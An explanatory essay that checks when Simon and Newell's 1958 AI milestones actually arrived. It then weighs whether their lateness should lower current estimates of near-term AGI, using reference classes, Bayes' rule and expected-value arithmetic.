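# Whether the late arrival of the 1958 AI milestones is evidence against short AGI timelines

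## What did Simon and Newell predict, and when did it happen?

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, made four predictions about what computers would achieve within ten years. One was that a computer would be world chess champion. That took almost forty years, and none of the other three clearly came true on time either. The predictions appeared in print in 1958, and people still cite them as a reason to doubt that AI will soon match the human mind, arguing that leading researchers were badly wrong about timing once and may be wrong in the same way now. In the same talk as the chess prediction, Simon also made a claim about the whole range of human thought, but he gave no date for it, and retellings can easily merge the two.

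### The talk and its forecasts

Simon spoke on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's national meeting in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. The society's journal published the talk early the next year as a paper by both men, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which describes the content as their joint work. The two shared the Turing Award, the best-known honour in computer science, in 1975, and Simon received the Nobel prize for economics in 1978.

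The talk distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known calculation, from ill-structured ones. A problem is ill-structured if its goal is vague, its important elements are not numbers, or no practical method of calculation exists. In one of the paper's examples, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs an answer in words. Simon and Newell thought most of the decisions that matter to a business were ill-structured, and that computers had just begun to handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer.

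Simon and Newell admitted that working examples were "still very few" and gave a list, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which they had written with their colleague J. C. Shaw, proved mathematical theorems. One computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several knew the rudiments of chess, and at least one designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music that Simon believed used Palestrina's counterpoint.

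On the strength of these programs, and of the speed at which research was moving, Simon predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a digital computer would write music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
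- psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

The full wording of the psychology forecast comes from *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a mailing-list post in which Sullivan checked the four forecasts shortly after the chess one came true.

Each forecast started from a program that already ran. Chess programs and a theorem prover existed, and researchers were using the ILLIAC computer to compose music. The psychology forecast had a prototype too, since researchers were using the theorem prover to predict how people behave when they look for a proof. Simon and Newell had to guess how long it would take to get from a first working version to the best in the world, and in 1957 they, like everyone else, had almost no experience on which to base that guess.

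Right after the four forecasts, Simon told the audience that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow quickly until, "in a visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is the only part of the talk about anything like what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Simon gave no date for it. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found it unclear what Simon meant by "a visible future". Given the ten-year forecasts around the phrase, Muehlhauser thought Simon sounded optimistic that highly general systems would come within a few decades. That is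 a fair reading of Simon's tone, but the estimate is Muehlhauser's.

So the talk contains a missed date for chess but none for AGI, and whether chess tells us anything about AGI is a separate question. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. If that were true, a computer chess champion in 1967 would have meant that general intelligence was close, but otherwise the four milestones are just hard tasks.

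Richard Bellman, a mathematician prominent in operations research, immediately attacked the forecasts in a letter to the same journal. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summarized his view of the predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to answer each charge. Bellman was right that the predictions were incorrect, at least about the dates.

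### When the milestones arrived

A simple way to measure the miss is the lateness ratio: the actual wait for an event divided by the predicted wait. An event that comes on time scores 1, and one that takes four times as long as predicted scores 4. All four forecasts had a predicted wait of ten years from November 1957, so the ratio is the number of years that passed, divided by ten. (Counting from the printed paper instead would change it by about 0.02.)

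| Milestone | Due | Earliest defensible arrival | Strict arrival | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | November 1967 | May 1997, Deep Blue | May 1997 | About 4 |
| Important new theorem | November 1967 | 1996, Robbins problem | May 2026, unit distance problem | 3.9 (earliest) or 6.9 (strict) |
| Music of aesthetic value | November 1967 | No firm date | No firm date | None |
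| Psychology as programs | November 1967 | No firm date | No firm date | None |

The chess milestone was reached on 11 May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*. That was 39 and a half years after the talk and 29 and a half years after the deadline. Sullivan pointed out that the match was not for the official title, but Simon and Newell had made an exception for rules that bar computers from competing. The exception is a poor reason to treat the forecast as cancelled, because no computer in 1967 was anywhere near strong enough for the rules to matter.

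The theorem is harder to date because the forecast requires it to be new and important, and requires the computer to both discover and prove it. People have proposed at least three arrival dates, spread over fifty years.

The earliest date is 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof needed a computer because it had far too many separate cases to check by hand. The theorem was certainly important, but mathematicians had conjectured it in the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken devised the argument and told the machine what to check. Sullivan put it among the proofs that had "required the use of computers and human thought", which seems right. Accepting the 1976 date gives a lateness ratio of 1.9, but requires a very generous reading of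 "discover and prove".

The Robbins problem fits the prediction better. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The question stayed open for some sixty years, until an automated reasoning program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States found the proof in 1996. The program itself searched for the proof, which was the part that had defeated people. Sullivan called it the closest match he could think of, but noted that the program "did not 'discover' this theorem", since Robbins had posed the question. Whether the result was important enough is a matter of taste. Still, 1996 is the earliest date one can defend without stretching the prediction's wording, and it is within a year of Deep Blue's chess victory.

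A strict reader would not count the prediction as fulfilled until 2026. On 20 May of that year, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had settled the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured a limit, and the model produced an infinite family of arrangements that exceed it. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The model, which was not built specifically for mathematics, found the result when OpenAI tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

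This result meets the condition about discovery better than the Robbins proof does, because the true statement was the opposite of the one Erdős had proposed and so had to be discovered. It also meets the condition about importance. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the Fields medallist Tim Gowers called it "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result from an AI working autonomously that was "exciting in itself", rather than as a sign of things to come.

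Two bigger mathematical results followed within months. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal system that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about ninety years. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If the 1958 forecast is read literally, the Riemann proof is a weaker case than the unit distance problem, since a human mathematician took part and most experts already believed the hypothesis. For any of the three results, the wait is 68 or 69 years and the lateness ratio is about 6.9.

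Nobody can date the other two forecasts firmly. In 1957 Simon already cited a "competent judge" who found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting", but no agreed panel of critics exists to decide when computer music went from interesting to having considerable aesthetic value. Sullivan noted in 1997 that computer models of thought were influential, but that psychology was too diverse for an easy verdict on the forecast about "most theories".

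The single figure usually given for how late the 1958 forecasts were, "forty years" or "four times as long", is therefore the figure for chess, and it also fits the lenient reading of the theorem. No ratio of actual to predicted time can be calculated for the claim about the whole range of human problems, because Simon did not say how long that would take.

### Reference classes and the outside view

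Drawing conclusions about AGI from these dates requires a few ideas from forecasting, most of which a building project can illustrate. Suppose a family wants to add a room to their house, and the builder promises it in four months, basing that figure on the steps involved: foundations, walls, roof and wiring. The family could instead ask their neighbours how long similar rooms took. Suppose ten nearby households have built one, two of them had it by the promised date, and the typical job took 50% longer than promised.

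Those ten jobs are a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one. The base rate of finishing on time, meaning how often it happened within the class, is two in ten. If the family goes by the neighbours' record instead of the builder's plan, they are taking the outside view. They will expect to wait about six months and will not be surprised if it takes longer.

It is hard to decide which neighbours' jobs to compare. The builder may say that most of them ran late because of a brick shortage that has since ended, or that another firm did them. Both could be true and relevant. But if the family excludes every job the builder objects to, they are left with one or two cases just like their own, which tell them very little, and if they exclude none, they may be judging a small brick room by the record of office blocks. The 1958 forecasts are hard to classify for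 the same reason. They count as forecasts by AI researchers, as forecasts by inventors about their own inventions, and as bold ten-year forecasts on any subject, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate in all three classes.

### What short timelines claim at the end of 2026

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities over a range of years. People with short timelines think AGI is likely within about five years, which at the end of 2026 means by about the end of 2031.

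Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people discussing AI timelines are talking about different things, including when a system with some particular ability exists, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change the course of events. The choice of definition alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

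The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published one of the clearest current statements of short timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reported that all the authors now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would more likely than not arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development down by much. The term means, roughly, AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

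That milestone covers one occupation. A system could reach it and still be unable to do the work of a good lawyer or a hospital consultant, so the milestone is not AGI. The group has another milestone that is closer to AGI, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is more demanding than AGI, which need not beat the top expert in every field. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

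The two milestones are linked because AI that can do AI research can help build better AI. Mowshowitz expects one to lead quickly to the other. The AI Futures Project was less definite in December 2025. In some runs of its model, the superhuman researcher led to AI far beyond human ability within months, but in others the acceleration stalled until more computing power became available. Someone could therefore accept the forecast for 2027 and still have fairly long timelines for AGI.

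The main reason for the November forecast was a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

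These forecasts move a good deal in both directions. In December 2025 the group revised its model and pushed the complete automation of coding, an easier milestone than the superhuman researcher, back to 2032. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Others who take the METR report seriously have moved their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows things down.

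## How are these forecasts used in arguments about AGI and its risks today?

People who say "the pioneers were wrong" in a debate about AGI may have any of four arguments in mind, and these lead to different conclusions. With their premises written out, they are:

- (a) Unreliable people. The founders of AI were badly wrong about dates. Those who now say AGI is near are the same kind of people, and people with such a record deserve no trust. Therefore everyone should ignore them.
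- (b) Right but early. The founders were right about what computers would do and wrong about when. Today's forecasters are making the same mistake. Therefore AGI will come, but later than they say.
- (c) Harder than it looks. AI has always turned out harder than researchers expected, and whatever misled them then still misleads them. Therefore AGI will be harder than they now expect.
- (d) Unbroken failure. Many people have predicted AGI by dates that have now passed, and it never came. Therefore it will not come by the dates people are naming today.

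Arguments (a) and (b) contradict each other. Someone who accepts (a) disregards the forecasts and keeps whatever date they would have believed without them, which could be early or late. Someone who accepts (b) trusts the forecasters about the direction of AI progress and corrects only the date. Argument (c) is about the problem rather than the forecasters, so it would apply even to a forecaster with a perfect record. Argument (d) requires no opinion about why the earlier forecasts failed.

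Arguments like these strongly influence the debate about AGI. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about AGI mostly because they interpret the history of technology differently, and much less because they disagree about technical facts.

### Who makes which argument

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, used two of the four in one lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026. He said there is "no question" that machines will eventually surpass people wherever people are intelligent, but that it will take "a while" (b), according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026). His reason was that human-level AI is almost certainly harder than researchers think, because in the past 70 years "it's always been much harder than we thought" (c), according to Brown University's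 *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He allowed at most that, in the next five years, researchers might become convinced they were on a good path.

Seventy years before the lecture, in 1956, the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field. In the university's account, though, LeCun mentioned neither Dartmouth nor Simon and Newell, and history was not his main evidence. He thinks large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text and which most AI companies are relying on, are a dead end because they cannot predict what an action will do in the physical world. His company, AMI Labs, had just raised over $1 billion to build an alternative. LeCun is therefore a pioneer with a stake in the answer, and anyone who follows (a) and dismisses pioneers' views on timing has to dismiss his as well.

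LeCun's remark leaves out why researchers would keep making the same mistake. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had offered an explanation five years earlier. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traced overconfidence to four errors:

- Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
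- They assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. Often the reverse is true: chess gave computers less trouble than walking down a crowded pavement.
- They name programs and tests after human abilities. A machine can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without being able to do what the name suggests.
- They assume that intelligence sits entirely in the brain and could work without a body.

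The second error arises because people are largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is, so they cannot see how much a machine would have to do. The founders underestimated this complexity. Newquist wrote in a 1994 history, quoted in Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy (2016), that the earliest researchers regarded their ignorance of how people think as a minor problem that they would overcome "within a matter of years".

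Mitchell cites several forecasts from the 1960s, including one by Simon, but not the chess forecast, and the first error she describes is a reason not to use it. If winning at chess brings a machine no closer to AGI than climbing a tree brings a monkey to the moon, the date of Deep Blue's victory is not evidence of how far away AGI is. The second error she describes supports a better argument for sceptics, which is that chess was one of the easier things to automate and still came thirty years after the deadline, so the hard things should take even longer.

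That inference was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now. Mitchell gave self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as examples of long-promised technologies that had proved unexpectedly hard, but conversational companions have since become an everyday product. Researchers' expectations have not always moved back, either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the date for AGI in a survey of AI academics moved from 2060 to 2047 in the year before the 2023 survey. This change in opinion doesn't prove anything about when AGI will come.

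The clearest use of (a) is in Yarrow Bouchard's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, using a strict definition that requires AGI to match people in reliability, creativity, adapting to new problems and learning from few examples. Among the reasons it gives are three recent failed predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by September at the latest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021. Many people in the self-driving industry expected fully autonomous cars to be widespread long before 2025. In an earlier post that year, Bouchard also pointed out that some of the well-known people who now predict AGI soon have predicted it before and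 been wrong.

This is a better argument than the one based on Simon and Newell's 1957 forecasts, because it relies on people's own records. Hinton's forecast is a stronger example than Amodei's, however. Hinton's deadline had passed about four years before Bouchard wrote, and radiologists were still at work. Amodei's had passed only weeks before, too recently to tell whether his forecast was entirely wrong or, as in (b), just early.

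In a 2025 forum discussion, Bouchard called the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop "wildly overoptimistic". The proposal named several problems, including how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and said that a well-chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance on "one or more" of them in a summer. That was optimistic, but it was a forecast of progress on at least one problem, not of AGI by the end of the summer.

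The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of LLMs, has moved from citing history to citing current events. His December 2022 slides, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, began with a 1967 forecast by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". Marcus commented, "In the beginning there was hubris". In *The last few months have been devastating*, Marcus (2025) instead pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5 had arrived late and disappointed, that the prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had said AGI was a decade away, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had criticised an OpenAI researcher for overblown claims about mathematics.

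Evidence of that kind is more relevant than anything from the 1950s, but it goes out of date fast. Seven months after the last of those events, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem. In October 2025, Bouchard suggested that anyone who doubted the weakness of LLMs should try to get a novel scientific discovery out of one, and that suggestion went out of date in the same way. The argument from history never does, since people can repeat it whatever the newest systems can do. But this is also its flaw, because if AGI does arrive, people will have been able to argue (d) just as easily the year before, with an even longer list of failures to support it.

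### The chess forecast in lists of failed AGI predictions

Serious critics LeCun, Mitchell, Bouchard and Marcus do not rely on the chess forecast, which appears mainly in lists. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a page of course material, puts it first, followed by later forecasts from Simon and Minsky, and says that such misjudgements help "calibrate our expectations for current AI forecasts". Its title is accurate, since all of these were predictions about AI, but a list like this becomes misleading when it is presented as a list of failed predictions of AGI.

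An anonymous website called Boys Who Cried AI collects 34 predictions and sorts them by subject. The deadline has passed for twenty of them, and the site marks all twenty as incorrect. Ten of those carry the label "AGI", but at least two of the ten were about something else. One is Simon and Newell's chess forecast, the first prediction in the collection. The other is a hope expressed in 2015 by Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, that his son would never need a driving licence.

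The mislabelling matters because (d) is an argument from counting, and its first premise concerns people who predicted AGI. A forecast about chess does not belong in the count, however late the milestone arrived. A few years after the talk, Simon made a forecast that does belong, when he predicted that machines would be able to do every kind of human work within twenty years. Mitchell, and Shah and colleagues, date this forecast to 1960, while the two lists date it to 1965. On either date, more than three times as long as Simon predicted has passed, and the forecast has not come true. A sceptic who wants to show that a founder of AI was wrong about AGI should cite this forecast rather than the one about chess.

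Even a correctly labelled list of failures has a limit, which is that whoever compiles it is looking for failures. A 100% failure rate on a site named after the boy who cried wolf says little about how often AI predictions fail in general. (The villagers in the fable, who reasoned as in (d), were right every time except the last.)

Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) uses the record more sensibly, because its argument can hold whether or not the next prediction of AGI fails. The article draws on a survey by two business academics, Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith, of predictions made since the 1950s. One prediction, from 1970, was that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The article argues that such predictions encourage projects like IBM's attempt to bring its Watson system into medicine, which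 use up time and money that could have gone to more promising work.

Some people now also dispute the second premise of (d), that AGI never came, and an essay in the journal *Nature* argued that it has arrived. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that such claims confuse high test scores with flexibility in the real world. On their view, the run of failed predictions continues. But if people can reasonably disagree about whether AGI is already here, they will also disagree about which recent predictions failed, so the number of failures depends on the definition of AGI.

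### The record as a reason to discount warnings

Some people also cite this history in debates about the dangers of AI. They argue roughly that warnings about AGI are urgent only if AGI is near, and that the people who say it is near have a bad record, so the warnings can wait.

Long before his lecture at Brown, LeCun said that robots would not take over the world any time soon because researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that society should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence, and that worrying about extinction distracts people from harms they can already observe.

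Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case without citing Simon and Newell. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a government that restricts what people may do because of a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from. It could come from the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory, or a forecaster's judgement. They argue that for human extinction caused by AI there are no similar events and no theory, which leaves only judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously.

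Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, put it at 0.38%. They distrust both figures but would give more weight to the second, because past research found that specialists forecast less well than people trained in forecasting. This is a milder and more defensible form of (a), because it replaces the experts with better forecasters instead of ignoring everybody. Here it cuts the estimated risk to about an eighth of the experts' figure.

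One reply from people who take the warnings seriously is that Simon and Newell were promising an audience results from their own young field. Such promises bring in money, as Marcus says the early hubris did. Someone who warns that AGI is near and dangerous is usually asking for limits on the field. If salesmanship explains why the milestones forecast in 1958 came late, there is less reason to expect the same error in a warning.

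This reply has some force, but the motives are hard to separate. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that some of those who warn about AI are company bosses hoping for regulations that would shut out their competitors. More importantly, the reply works only if motive caused the error. If Mitchell is right that people misjudge the problem because they cannot see how complex their own thinking is, a frightened researcher will misjudge it as badly as a hopeful one. Promises and warnings differ more clearly in the consequences of a mistake. Believing a false promise wastes money and patience, whereas people who dismiss a true warning lose the time they had to prepare.

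A second reply is that a bad forecasting record is a reason to treat a wide range of dates for AGI as possible. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, make this argument in a 2025 paper on the company's approach to making it safe. They concede that AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record" and quote Simon's twenty-year forecast as an example. They also cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who erred in the other direction when he dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Within days, Leo Szilard had thought of the neutron chain reaction. Shah and colleagues conclude that nobody should put too much probability on any single course of events. They call it plausible that by 2030 there will be AI that matches at least the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

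Sceptics of rapid change have also made inaccurate forecasts. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of the idea that technology is accelerating without limit, fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini note that the figure in the United States is now around 92%, though Modis had said the estimate was only notional. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a similar objection to their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, asking how they could know that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable.

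Uncertainty should raise some estimates and lower others. Someone who gives a 90% chance of AGI within five years should lower that estimate after learning how poor such forecasts are, while someone who gives well under 0.1%, as Bouchard did for a slightly longer period, should raise it. Whether there should also be a general shift towards later dates depends on the direction of past errors. If forecasters have missed in both directions, the range of dates should be wider, but if they have nearly always been too early, the whole range should move later. Shah and colleagues reason as if AI forecasts have missed in both directions, and LeCun reasons as if they have nearly always been too early.

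### Does a smaller probability still justify precautions?

The third reply is to accept the discount and consider what follows from it. Suppose a government believes there is a 30% chance of AGI within ten years. After reading about the 1958 forecasts and later ones, its advisers decide that people who make such estimates are usually too optimistic, and they cut the figure to 10%. The following numbers are invented to show the effect of that cut.

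Assume that if AGI arrives within the ten years, there is a 5% chance that it causes a disaster costing $1 trillion. A programme of safety testing would reduce that 5% to 4%. The programme's expected benefit is then the chance of AGI, multiplied by the one percentage point of risk it removes, multiplied by the cost of the disaster:

- at 30%: 0.30 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $3 billion;
- at 10%: 0.10 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

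The discount changes the decision only if the programme costs between $1 billion and $3 billion. At $500 million it is worth having on either estimate, and at $5 billion it is too expensive on both. In general, cutting the probability to a third cuts the benefit to a third, so it overturns the case only for precautions whose original benefit was less than three times their cost. A cut from 30% to 10% is therefore far too small to support advisers who use the record to argue against all precautions.

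A sceptic has several good answers, the most obvious being that the government could wait and spend the money better later, because the 20 percentage points taken off the next ten years have mostly moved to later years, when everyone will know more. Shah and colleagues would object that waiting may leave too little time to prepare. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which people have to start preparing for the most severe harms before there is clear evidence that AI can cause them. For that reason they concentrate on safety measures that developers could add to current systems quickly. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for precautions that a government can put in place quickly than for those that take years to develop.

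The sceptic can also question the numbers. The original 30% is a guess rather than a measurement, so a third of it is also a guess. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that are settled soon and resemble earlier ones. A superforecaster's 17% is meaningful because about 17% of the things they have given that probability have happened. No one has such a record for AGI. The 5% and the one-point reduction have even less support than the 30%, and the result depends on them just as much.

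Weighing a disaster by its probability will justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They worry that with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could seem to require stopping AI development altogether. The comparison fits some arguments about AI, but not those based on a 10% chance of AGI, which is far from tiny. The chance of extinction is separate and smaller. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated it by comparing AGI with various sets of past events and got anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070, depending on the comparison. Freitas Groff concluded that the risk was too large to count as a Pascal-style case, but a range that wide gives a government little help in deciding how much to spend.

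The sceptic's best answer is that some precautions may increase the risk. The example assumed that safety testing lowers it, which seems reasonable. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on developing AI or releasing it openly, because they think these would probably make a catastrophe more likely. If a restriction raised the chance of disaster from 5% to 6%, it would add $1 billion to the expected loss at a 10% chance of AGI and $3 billion at 30%, before enforcement costs. The restriction would be a mistake on either estimate, so a government deciding whether to adopt it would gain nothing by settling when AGI will arrive.

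## How far should the missed dates move an estimate made now?

The advisers in that example cut their estimate from 30% to 10% by feel. They could have calculated the cut with Bayes' rule, treating the missed dates as evidence, or by counting the years in which people have tried and failed to build AGI. Someone who has estimated a date instead of a probability can correct it using how late the chess milestone was. All of these methods need inputs that nobody has measured, so the answers are rough, but the arithmetic shows what someone must assume to justify a large cut.

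### The missed dates as evidence

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 30% becomes 30/70, or 0.43. The revised odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

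Suppose someone who has not yet thought about the 1958 forecasts gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Suppose also that the forecasts had an 80% chance of missing their dates if AGI arrives by then, and a 95% chance if it does not. All three numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, which lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.36 and the probability from 30% to 26.5%.

The same calculation can be done in whole numbers. Out of 1,000 possible histories, AGI arrives by 2030 in 300, and 240 of those include the missed dates. Of the other 700 histories, 665 include them. AGI therefore arrives by 2030 in 240 of the 905 histories with missed dates, or 26.5%.

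The 80% and 95% are guesses, but a much wider gap between them would be hard to defend. The deadline was in 1967, 63 years before 2030. Even if AGI arrives in 2030, progress will have been slow by the founders' standards, and a chess champion arriving thirty years late is easily consistent with that. We should expect roughly this miss whether AGI is four years away or forty, so it is weak evidence for one over the other.

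The missed dates would justify a cut from 30% to 10% only if they were almost four times as probable without AGI by 2030 as with it. If the dates had a 95% chance of being missed without AGI by 2030, they would need about a 25% chance of being missed with it. So anyone who justifies the advisers' cut by this evidence alone has to believe that Simon and Newell would probably have been right about 1967 if AGI were coming by 2030.

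Some people should not make even the small cut. Most people who estimate AGI timelines already know that early AI researchers were too optimistic. If they accounted for that when they arrived at 30%, lowering the figure again would count the same evidence twice.

### How newer evidence screens off the old

A parcel that leaves the warehouse three days late will probably arrive late. But if the tracking page shows that it is in a van two streets away, the late departure no longer matters. Statisticians say that the newer, more direct fact screens off the older one. Once both probabilities in the likelihood ratio of Bayes' rule are conditioned on the newer fact, they are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate does not change.

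What AI systems can do at the end of 2026 is more recent evidence than the missed dates. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. That person would learn a lot from hearing that no computer was chess champion in 1967. Everyone else would learn less from it, because they can observe current AI systems directly.

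Current forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues have projected several recent trends forward to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Continuing the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line gave a date before the end of 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation gave late 2027, and researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave the middle of 2028. None of these trends depends on Simon and Newell's predictions.

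This direct evidence doesn't make the missed dates completely irrelevant, though, because some of it is opinion. Lifland and colleagues warn that the researchers' own reports may be too optimistic, and METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up is a guess. People can also misjudge how far a machine is from AGI even when they can see exactly what it does. Simon and Newell had working programs in 1957 and still misjudged how far those were from a chess champion.

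### Whether to trust the forecasters

The missed dates could matter more than the first calculation suggests, because few people can judge for themselves how close AGI is. They rely partly on what AI researchers tell them, and the 1958 forecasts are evidence about how well AI researchers judge such things.

Suppose the advisers would put the chance of AGI within ten years at 10% on their own, but raised it to 30% because many experts expect it soon. Going from 10% to 30% means treating the experts' statements as almost four times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. If the advisers conclude from the history of AI that this ratio should be only 2, their estimate falls to 18%. If they conclude that experts would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and their estimate returns to 10%.

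Distrust of experts can justify the whole cut from 30% to 10%, though the missed dates can't justify it as direct evidence. Distrust can't justify going below 10%, because that is what the advisers believed before they listened to anyone. It also gives no reason to change the estimate of someone who reached 30% by studying the systems and ignoring the experts.

The 1958 forecasts came from two people, neither of whom is making forecasts today. The four failures were also not four separate tests, because the two men made all the forecasts on the same evening and in the same way, by guessing how quickly an early program would improve. If they overestimated the speed of progress in general, all four forecasts would be late.

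Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, proved that a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where every pair of errors has the same correlation r, n forecasts are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.8, a reasonable guess for forecasts this closely linked, Simon and Newell's four forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand such forecasts would be worth no more than 1.25.

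Treating the four missed forecasts as independent makes a big difference to the estimate. If the 80% and 95% in the first calculation applied to a single missed forecast, multiplying in all four as though they were independent would lower the estimate from 30% to 17.7%. Counting them as equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasts would lower it to about 26%.

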